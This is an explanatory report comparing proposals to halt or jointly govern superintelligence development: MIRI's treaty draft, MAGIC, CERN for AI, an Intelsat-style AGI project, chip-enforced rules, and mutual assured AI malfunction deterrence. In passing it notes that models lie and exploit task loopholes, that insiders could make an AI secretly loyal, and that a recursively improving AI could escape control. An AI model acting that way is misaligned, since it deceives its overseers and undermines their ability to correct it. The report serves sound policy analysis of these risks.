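Relatively few people could do such research. The contributor lists for six leading models contain about 2,700 names, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects border on restricted research. Governments could also help the researchers find other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research.

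American law has restricted ideas before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided the question.

Research is still the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Scher and colleagues accept that work on a different approach to AI might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware.

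Tracking researchers also depends on people doing the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to superintelligence simply by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that if AI became able to automate much of its own development, a treaty would also need more invasive checks to control what finished models did. AI has since done a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a treaty signed now would probably need those checks from the start.

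### Outsiders, violators and states that leave

A halt by only a few countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The draft therefore puts heavy pressure on other countries to join.

Members could not normally sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to a country outside the agreement. They would also need permission to sell it other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, such as the processors in modern phones. The country could still rent monitored chips abroad, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this access too. If it joined, it could buy and run its own chips under inspection.

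A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to answer it. The Council could then demand more monitoring, confiscate hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII also permits "protective actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members would have to try peaceful pressure first. An attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit civilian harm and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these terms, but the promise would not bind non-members.

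This procedure would add little deterrence between the two leading powers because the Council acts only by consensus, so either could block a finding that it had cheated or that its own attack was unjustified. The remaining deterrent would be force, which states can threaten without a treaty. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to state the threat because they think clear consequences deter better. Their precedents include the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, after which Iran shut inspectors out of its enrichment plants.

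A state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and after leaving it would still be open to attack if it pursued superintelligence. A small country might comply, but the United States or China would hardly dismantle its AI industry in order to leave. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards left out of the draft, such as kill switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's clusters.

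### From a declaration to a halt

The report sketches a gradual route to the treaty, which Scher and colleagues call hypothetical:

1. Washington and Beijing promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance.
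3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on safety, while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once safety researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree on methods that work, and a cautious project under global monitoring is ready to proceed. Changing the treaty would require both governments' consent, so either could keep the halt in place for at least as long as both remained members.

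The gradual route has a drawback on MIRI's own assumptions, because algorithms improve and chips spread while negotiators build trust. The book version advises against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of control.

### The case for a halt

The argument for the treaty rests on four claims:

1. Superintelligence built soon, with methods like today's, would probably be catastrophic.
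2. Nobody yet knows how to make it safe.
3. States can verify a halt.
4. The leading states could come to prefer a halt to a race.

MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that much lower estimates would also justify the treaty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. But the other 62% did not, and all such figures are opinions about a technology that does not yet exist. Societies have also managed most dangerous technologies by building defences and adapting. Scher and colleagues reply that no other industry is allowed to run a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that AI will probably make possible at least one weapon, perhaps a biological one, that defences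 cannot stop in time. The 10% argument is strong only if a halt would remove most of the risk without adding a comparable one, such as a war over a suspected data centre.

The claim that nobody can make superintelligence safe starts from how developers build AI. No one can read a model's goals from its hundreds of billions of weights or set those goals by hand. Developers still struggle to stop models from lying or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Optimists answer that AI could soon do the safety research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues think early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need to trust these systems or find a way to get useful work from them without trusting them. Still, Scher and colleagues concede that using AI for safety research might work if developers were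 far more cautious than they are now, and that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. This concession is important because governments would accept five years much more easily than an open-ended halt.

Verification looks most convincing for large training runs and least convincing for small clusters and new ideas, where a determined government could concentrate its cheating. Scher and colleagues rely on several sources of evidence, including intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, who would have a right to asylum abroad. In 2025 they believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if it took effect immediately, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. The stock of chips has grown rapidly since then, which weakens that judgement.

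The political claim faces the plainest objection, that neither government wants a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, and President Trump rejected even a slowdown in September 2026. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, after a near miss or a surge of public support, and that governments would then need a text to work from. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives this some support, because states in it prefer a joint pause once they judge that a catastrophe would be harmful enough. But a leader could accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still trust their own country to control it.

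### The costs MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would have several drawbacks. The world would forgo any benefits of more capable general-purpose AI, for decades if necessary. Companies and financial markets would suffer. The United States would give up its lead in AI, and Chinese inspectors could block any American training run above 10^22 FLOP.

Verification could also leak secrets. Inspectors would not be allowed to remove data from a training site, but the Technical Body would have to pass everything it received to both governments unfiltered. The Chinese government might therefore see an American company's submission. The approved list would limit the damage somewhat, since monitored training runs could not use new methods.

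The treaty could also enable authoritarian abuse. Governments would concentrate computing in fewer places, monitor how people used it and track researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight, and argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That danger arises only if someone builds a superintelligence that obeys them, which MIRI considers unlikely with present methods. The treaty would create surveillance powers even if nobody could have built such a system.

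### The pause button and A Narrow Path

Other plans for a halt emphasize different measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop training above a compute threshold. The proposal combines limits built into chips, records of who holds them, and legal controls on production and export. If chip licences expired periodically, for instance, a regulator could start a pause by refusing to renew them.

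Regulators would lower the threshold whenever better algorithms let a new model match an older one's performance with less compute. MIRI's draft restricts research because MIRI expects repeated cuts to eventually bring the threshold within reach of home computers. The pause button also depends more on hardware, and its most secure version would need FlexHEG, which is still years away.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also identify a problem with one of MIRI's options, in Article VII, which would allow inspectors to slow the connections between chips so that the chips could be used to answer users' questions but not to train large models. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already achieved similar training results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth before MIRI published its draft, so slowing the connections may not prevent training for much longer.

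A Narrow Path, a plan by staff of the campaign group ControlAI, starts with national laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies then keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states, and the plan turns to the benefits of advanced AI only after that. Governments could start without a deal between the United States and China, but each would have to restrain its own industry before it had firm assurance that its rivals would do the same.

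Some researchers who share MIRI's fears would accept a slowdown instead of a halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan by six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Governments might agree to this more readily, but inspectors would have to judge how fast each side was advancing, which is harder than checking that nobody trains above a fixed limit.

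## Joint control of development: one international project or one rulebook for all chips

MIRI's treaty would stop frontier training everywhere. Other proposals would let it continue as long as no single government controlled it. States could move all frontier work into one joint project, or leave today's developers in place and agree on rules for the chips they use. Many of these proposals concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Their supporters expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, perhaps quickly.

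### The case against a national Manhattan Project

The main alternative to joint control is a race between national projects. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Supporters of such a race, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage.

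Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that premise and argue that it makes racing a mistake. If an American system could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It might also fail to notice the project, though the size of the data centres makes that unlikely. Or it might hold back because it expected to win, but then the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

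Winning would be dangerous too. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve faster than rivals can respond, and AI that improves that fast is also the hardest to control. Even if the United States kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*q* for restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) for racing. Restraint is better when *q* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%, so even weak verification might be enough to justify it.

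That low figure depends on the assumption that racing alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, so trust would not be enough.

The premise of a decisive advantage is also disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If so, states have less reason to race or to attack a rival that does. Rendall and colleagues answer that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. They also think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, in which case an American crash programme could provoke a race.

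Katzke and Futerman want a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. Others, who think someone should build it or that someone will, propose a joint project to address the same dangers.

### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest plan of this kind, in which a single laboratory would have the sole right to train models above a compute threshold. The suggested threshold is 10^24 FLOP, the same as in MIRI's ban. Member states would make cloud companies refuse larger jobs from anyone else, keep a directory of AI chips, and deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out.

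The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to reproduce those abilities in a form they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger systems only after succeeding. Because they would have no competitors, they could pause whenever safety research stalled.

MAGIC would keep its sensitive systems off the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and promise not to do similar work elsewhere after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore. They find the Manhattan Project encouraging because the US military kept it secret from 1942 to 1946, even though up to 130,000 people worked on it. Katzke and Futerman see it as a warning because key information leaked to the Soviet Union. A leak from MAGIC could be worse, since a spy who copied a model would have the finished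 product.

The United States and China could found the consortium with a first group of supporters, and every other country could join. Open membership makes secrets harder to keep, so Hausenloy and colleagues would let all members take part in the moratorium but admit fewer to the most advanced research. All members would share the benefits, probably starting with scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on to another country. If general-purpose systems later proved safe, members would also share the profits. *Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC as a form of democratic oversight, but countries excluded from the most advanced research would mostly have to trust what the others told them.

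Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would accept the moratorium. It would be hard to enforce, because sites too small for satellites to recognise could exceed such a low threshold within days.

### A CERN for AI

European proposals for a "CERN for AI" take their name from the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Next Web (2024) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. *CERN for AI*, a report by the Brussels think tank International Center for Future Generations, recommended a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. The yearly share, €10–12 billion, is roughly the cost of one Colossus 1 data centre.

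*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) followed with an institutional design. According to its publisher, the Centre for Future Generations, member countries would keep ultimate control, with guidance from two expert boards. The first members would be EU and EEA states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at a lower tier without access to sensitive technology.

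Such a laboratory would not stop OpenAI or DeepSeek from training models, so by itself it would add a developer to the race. Countries share CERN's collider because a second one would cost too much, so nobody has to ban private colliders. But several companies can already afford to develop frontier AI, so giving the laboratory a monopoly would require a law and a way to enforce it. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens ask for a single large centre and warn against diluting the idea. Their aim is European technological sovereignty rather than slowing a race.

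*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for "bridge powers" (mid-sized economies) to pool their computing, data and talent and build frontier models together. The Paris Peace Forum, which published the plan, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that such countries can't match the United States or China across the whole industry. Leicht's *The Moonshot* objects that nobody with this ambition has worked out how to protect the project from American coercion and angry voters at the same time.

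### How Intelsat was governed

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, draws on telecommunications instead. Intelsat, an international organisation, built the first global network of communications satellites. Like AGI, these satellites were both commercially and strategically valuable.

The United States could have built the network alone. It chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and because other countries would have to build or permit the ground stations. It negotiated only with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and avoided the UN, where it expected a demand for one vote per country. The founders signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that began the process.

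Members invested capital and paid for the service. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private company created by Congress, managed the system and hired contractors to build the satellites. Firms from member countries won contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

Votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The American share was 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so the United States could win an ordinary vote alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, which required the support of at least some Europeans. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held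 exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay a budget but couldn't block it permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat. By then the network had covered the globe for four years. A Soviet rival launched in 1971 stayed small.

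The promise to renegotiate would be hard to repeat for AGI. The United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up later influence it expected to lose anyway. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that a country whose lead was growing might refuse the same deal. It might also be strong enough by the renegotiation date to ignore its promise.

Armed forces could build separate satellites for secret messages, but a general-purpose model has military uses whatever its owner intended. Unlike a satellite, a model can be stolen by copying a file, and its failure could endanger the countries that paid for it. But America's allies have more leverage over AI than they had over satellites, because AI chips depend on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands.

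Intelsat's monopoly was also temporary. The interim agreements ruled out regional satellite systems, but the 1973 agreements set up a procedure for approving them. Competition helped push Intelsat to privatise in 2001. A monopoly meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would need to last as long as the danger did.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the analogy into a draft treaty. MacAskill, who wrote it, calls it work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but it is useful because its voting rules are exact enough to test.

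The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need permission to train anything above 10^27 FLOP outside the project. This limit is a thousand times MAGIC's and much easier to enforce with satellites.

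| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First members** | United States, China and supporters | European states and close partners | United States and eight allies |
| **Control** | Shared among member states | Member states, with two advisory boards | Votes by investment, 52% American |
| **Work outside the project** | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Allowed | Needs permission above 10^27 FLOP |
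| **Protection of models** | One isolated, guarded site | Tiered access to technology | Encrypted models, with parts held by each founder |
| **Benefits** | Discoveries and profits for all members | Trustworthy AI for Europe | Profits by investment, with a share for outsiders |

Investment would determine the votes. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15%. The treaty would reserve another 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that train nothing above the limit without permission and don't attack members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

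The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would require two-thirds of the vote, so the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, or nearly all of the other founders' 15. The main proposal also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to consent, so any four could block a decision.

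The draft treaty at the end leaves out this second test. Suppose companies bought all of the 23%, which carries no votes when they hold it. If the rules then counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and could take every major decision by itself.

Several safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. Half the computing would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. But the weights have to be unlocked for the model to run, so soldiers could take over an American data centre and copy them unless the hardware kept them hidden while the model was running.

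Countries in good standing would share 10% of the profits even if they never joined. Half of that share would be split equally between countries and half by population. With 190 such countries, one with 1% of the world's population would get about 0.076% of the profits, or $760 million out of every $1 trillion. These countries could also buy access to some models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty.

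China could join, but only as an ordinary member. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he assumes Washington wouldn't accept it there. Even if China bought the entire 23% and received its share of the reserved 10%, it would have about 24% of the vote, too little to block a major decision. Beijing would probably see the project as an American one that other countries are allowed to join. Belfield's proposal for a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies would have the same problem.

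### Shared rules for many developers

The other approach lets companies and governments keep their own projects. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes agreements that rely on FlexHEG, the sealed enclosure and supervising processor around each AI chip. The agreements differ in how much decision-making they leave to the chip.

In a *verification-based* agreement, the chips only report. Each government can still run whatever it likes on them and refuse to answer questions, but other governments may then stop complying too.

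In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, such as training above a threshold unless the model has passed certain safety tests. A government chooses its own projects within the rules, but it can't change the rules alone, and it can leave the agreement only as fast as it can make unrestricted chips.

*Discretionary* controls let an authority decide case by case. For example, it could refuse to renew expiring licences for chips that their owner has reported missing. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require several states' approval before a large new training run. This leaves the least to national choice, because other states could refuse a project that broke no written rule. They could also block a run because of a danger that nobody had known how to guard against in software.

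Aarne and Petrie think the verification-based agreement may be the most stable, even though it has no means of enforcement. Under this agreement, a cheater's rival can respond at once, so the cheater might have a 60% chance of winning. In their model, with the same prize of 1.5 and 10% chance of catastrophe as before, cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.81, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips would face a rival whose chips were still locked. If that raised the cheater's chance of winning to 85%, cheating would be worth 1.15.

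An agreement that relies on verification alone could collapse suddenly. Both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for the methods they had agreed to avoid.

The same model shows why a leading country might never sign. Without concessions from its rival, a country with an 80% chance of winning would prefer the agreement only if it thought a race carried more than about a 17% chance of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Most governments would prefer defeat to extinction, so some would be more willing to risk a race than the model suggests.

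Safety rules also don't settle who ends up stronger. A country that is behind may want a guarantee of the *balance of power*, such as equal limits on compute or access to the leader's models. The leader would rather give a *sovereignty* guarantee, a promise not to build anything that threatens other countries' nuclear deterrents. That promise would be very hard to check, because a new weapon could come from almost any part of a country's research. A weaker country that accepted it might also not discover a violation until it was too weak to object. Aarne and Petrie expect weaker countries to press early for the stronger balance-of-power guarantee, while they still have leverage.

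### Four votes out of five

Any of these arrangements needs a rule for how many governments must agree. Suppose the United States, China, the EU, Japan and India vote on large training runs, and each run needs four of the five votes. Any two members can then block a run, because only three votes remain.

Now suppose that each member, judging independently, approves 90% of safe runs and 30% of dangerous ones. The chances of approval under different rules would be as follows.

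| Votes needed | Who can block a run | Safe run approved | Dangerous run approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Any three members | 99% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | Any two members | 92% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | Any one member | 59% | 0.2% |

Requiring unanimity would stop almost every dangerous run, but also about 40% of safe ones. A three-vote rule would rarely cause deadlock, but the United States, the EU and Japan could approve their own runs and reject all of China's. Governments vote in blocs, so the real figures would be worse.

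Raising the threshold to four only partly protects China, because it helps China block projects it fears but not get its own approved. China and India together could now block the others' runs, but the United States and Japan could also block China's. If India sided with the Americans, the other four could approve one another's projects and refuse every Chinese one.

The parties could instead allow every run unless four members voted to stop it. This would prevent three members from shutting down a rival's industry, but it would also let any two protect a dangerous project. Whether runs are allowed or banned by default may therefore matter as much as the number of votes required.

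For rules that expire, Aarne and Petrie suggest two thresholds. All the main powers would have to sign a new rule, but a majority could extend an existing one. With five members, one government could block a change, but it would take three to let the rules lapse and lock everyone's chips. The drawback is that the government least worried about AI would set the level of safety.

If one signature were enough to extend the existing rules, a government could vote for stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for chips it had hidden. Aarne and Petrie suggest numbering each approval inside a tamper-proof device so that nobody could sign two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

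### Would one project be safer?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most careful analysis of centralisation, but it examines only whether the West should merge its AGI projects. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging them would be "probably net bad". Much of the reasoning also applies to an international project.

| | One joint project | Shared rules on chips |
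|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | Ends between members, but may speed up against outsiders | Continues within the agreed limits |
| **Safety effort** | Time to pause, but no competitors to find faults | Minimum standards and several teams |
| **Theft** | One well-guarded target of enormous value | Many targets with uneven protection |
| **Error** | Fewer attempts, with one set of blind spots | More attempts, and a flawed rule or chip affects everyone |
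| **Abuse of power** | By whoever runs the project | By whoever can change rules or refuse approval |
| **Exit** | A host country may seize the equipment | Immediate with verification, slower with enforced rules |

Merging Western companies' AI projects would end the race between them and pool their chips. The larger lead might let the West slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal models or blockading Taiwan. A project that included China would largely avoid this problem, but it would be much harder to create, and its members would have to share their most sensitive technology with the rival they feared most.

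Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could curb the worst of the racing while keeping some of these benefits. The strongest safety argument for a single project is that it would mean fewer attempts. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, compared with 5% for a single developer. This advantage disappears if the single project is careless and no outsider knows enough to notice.

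Hadshar and Davidson don't think it is clear whether a single project would reduce the risk of theft. It would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the best government protection, but it would also attract more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

Their main objection is that one project would concentrate power. It would have no competitors with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and its leaders would work closely with the government. Insiders could train the AI to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer outsiders would be able to find out. A charter could require checks and balances, but the project's leaders could drop them more easily than they could get rid of a competitor. Katzke and Futerman's worry about coups also applies here, because joint ownership doesn't by itself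 determine who gives the system its orders.

MacAskill's 2026 proposal is partly an answer to this. He argues that a coalition is less likely than one country to slide into dictatorship, because each member fears the others and will insist on safeguards. He tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. His argument is convincing only if the partners can stop the United States, and the voting rules in his draft may not let them. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes the proposal, says the group doesn't plan to take most of this work further.

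Shared rules look safer on this point as long as the chips only report. Once chips enforce rules or need approval to run, the governments that hold the signing keys could use those keys against a rival. But a member could keep its own engineers, models and data centres, which would leave it far better able to resist than a minority partner in someone else's project.

A joint project could begin sooner than chip-enforced rules, because it could use ordinary data centres, while the rules would have to wait for FlexHEG. But its monopoly would still depend on verifying that nobody was training a rival model elsewhere. Hadshar and Davidson mention a compromise in which several projects could operate, but a central body would have to approve any significantly more capable AI. Inspectors could start enforcing this rule at known data centres before chips could enforce it themselves. Aarne and Petrie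 think that shared vetoes or shared access to models could later grow into a joint project.

Governments could also develop verification technology together before choosing between these plans. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that even a government with its own AGI project could do this, since all the countries involved would gain from a common standard. The United States and the Soviet Union were still competing in nuclear weapons in 1988 when they jointly tested seismic methods for checking a treaty they had signed in 1974.

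## Deterrence by threat of sabotage: mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China could restrain each other through fear alone, without first agreeing to a treaty or joint project. Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

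They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. The paper predicts that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans it, and recommends steps to make the resulting standoff more stable.

### The ladder and its safeguards

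The threat of sabotage is mainly meant to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. They consider a recursion the most plausible way for one state to pull far ahead, and also a plausible way for that state to lose control of the AI it builds.

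A state worried by a rival's AI project would respond in stages. It would first spy on the project, then interfere with it covertly, and then turn to open cyberattacks. The last stages would be physical attacks on data centres and hostilities that extend beyond AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival time to back down and shows it how seriously the other state takes the threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss in advance which projects would provoke an attack, and companies to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival fears a breakout, a dash for dominance that nobody could stop in time. Inspections would help each side tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

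The argument depends on five premises:

1. A lead in AI could become decisive.
2. Rivals can see it coming.
3. Sabotage would work.
4. Sabotage would not start a wider war.
5. All sides know this.

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, roughly estimates the probability of a shorter version of the argument, with China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The combined probability is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that a series of steps can be unlikely overall even when each step is plausible. If each of the full argument's five premises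 had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all five held.

### Could a lead become decisive?

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any state would get that far ahead. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models.

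A defender of the paper replied in a comment beneath their essay that the gap in capability matters more than the gap in time. A rival six months behind normally lacks six months' worth of progress, but if the leader advances ten times as fast, the same delay leaves the rival lacking five years' worth of progress at the usual pace. The first premise therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research.

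The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For eleven weeks in 2026, its staff reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, and that it attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over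 the next year.

At METR's central estimate of twice the earlier pace, a rival six months behind Anthropic would lack what used to be a year of progress. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, the gap would be about eight to eighteen months. The central estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models, and it is less informative about complex work without clear answers.

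Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But by the end of November, according to the headline of DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), DeepMind's new chief had credited recursive self-improvement for the recent gains of Gemini, the company's main model. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the chief meant something much looser than an intelligence recursion, or the situation changed within weeks.

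A test by Epoch AI suggests that full automation is still some way off. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, even with thousands of dollars of computing time. This was a single comparison, but it tested a complete research project. AI is speeding up research in at least one leading company, but the public evidence falls well short of showing a recursion.

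Even a large lead might not be decisive. Delaney notes that states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attack on a whole arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. New discoveries would also need testing and manufacturing, which could take years. But Mazarr accepts that perceptions would matter at least as much as reality. China could sabotage an American project because it feared a decisive lead, even if the fear was mistaken.

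### Would a rival see it coming?

Satellites can find the largest data centres, but they can't show what discoveries are being made inside. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, compute and data centres are unreliable guides to progress because new algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its American rivals. American analysts might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was racing to build superintelligence.

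METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard the judgement is. METR had the company's cooperation, access to company data and interviews with staff, but still could not say with confidence whether progress had sped up by a third or tripled. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same estimate from outside, while the company's government tried to mislead it.

Rival states may also have no clear moment to react to. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a state can advance in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. A model built to be good at programming will also be good at AI research, whatever its developer intended. If the red line is working recursive self-improvement, the time between permitted use and a decisive weapon may be too short for anyone to notice and respond.

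Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But such an attack would be obvious. A vague threat is much less useful against a gradual change inside a company's computers, because the two governments could disagree about whether it has happened.

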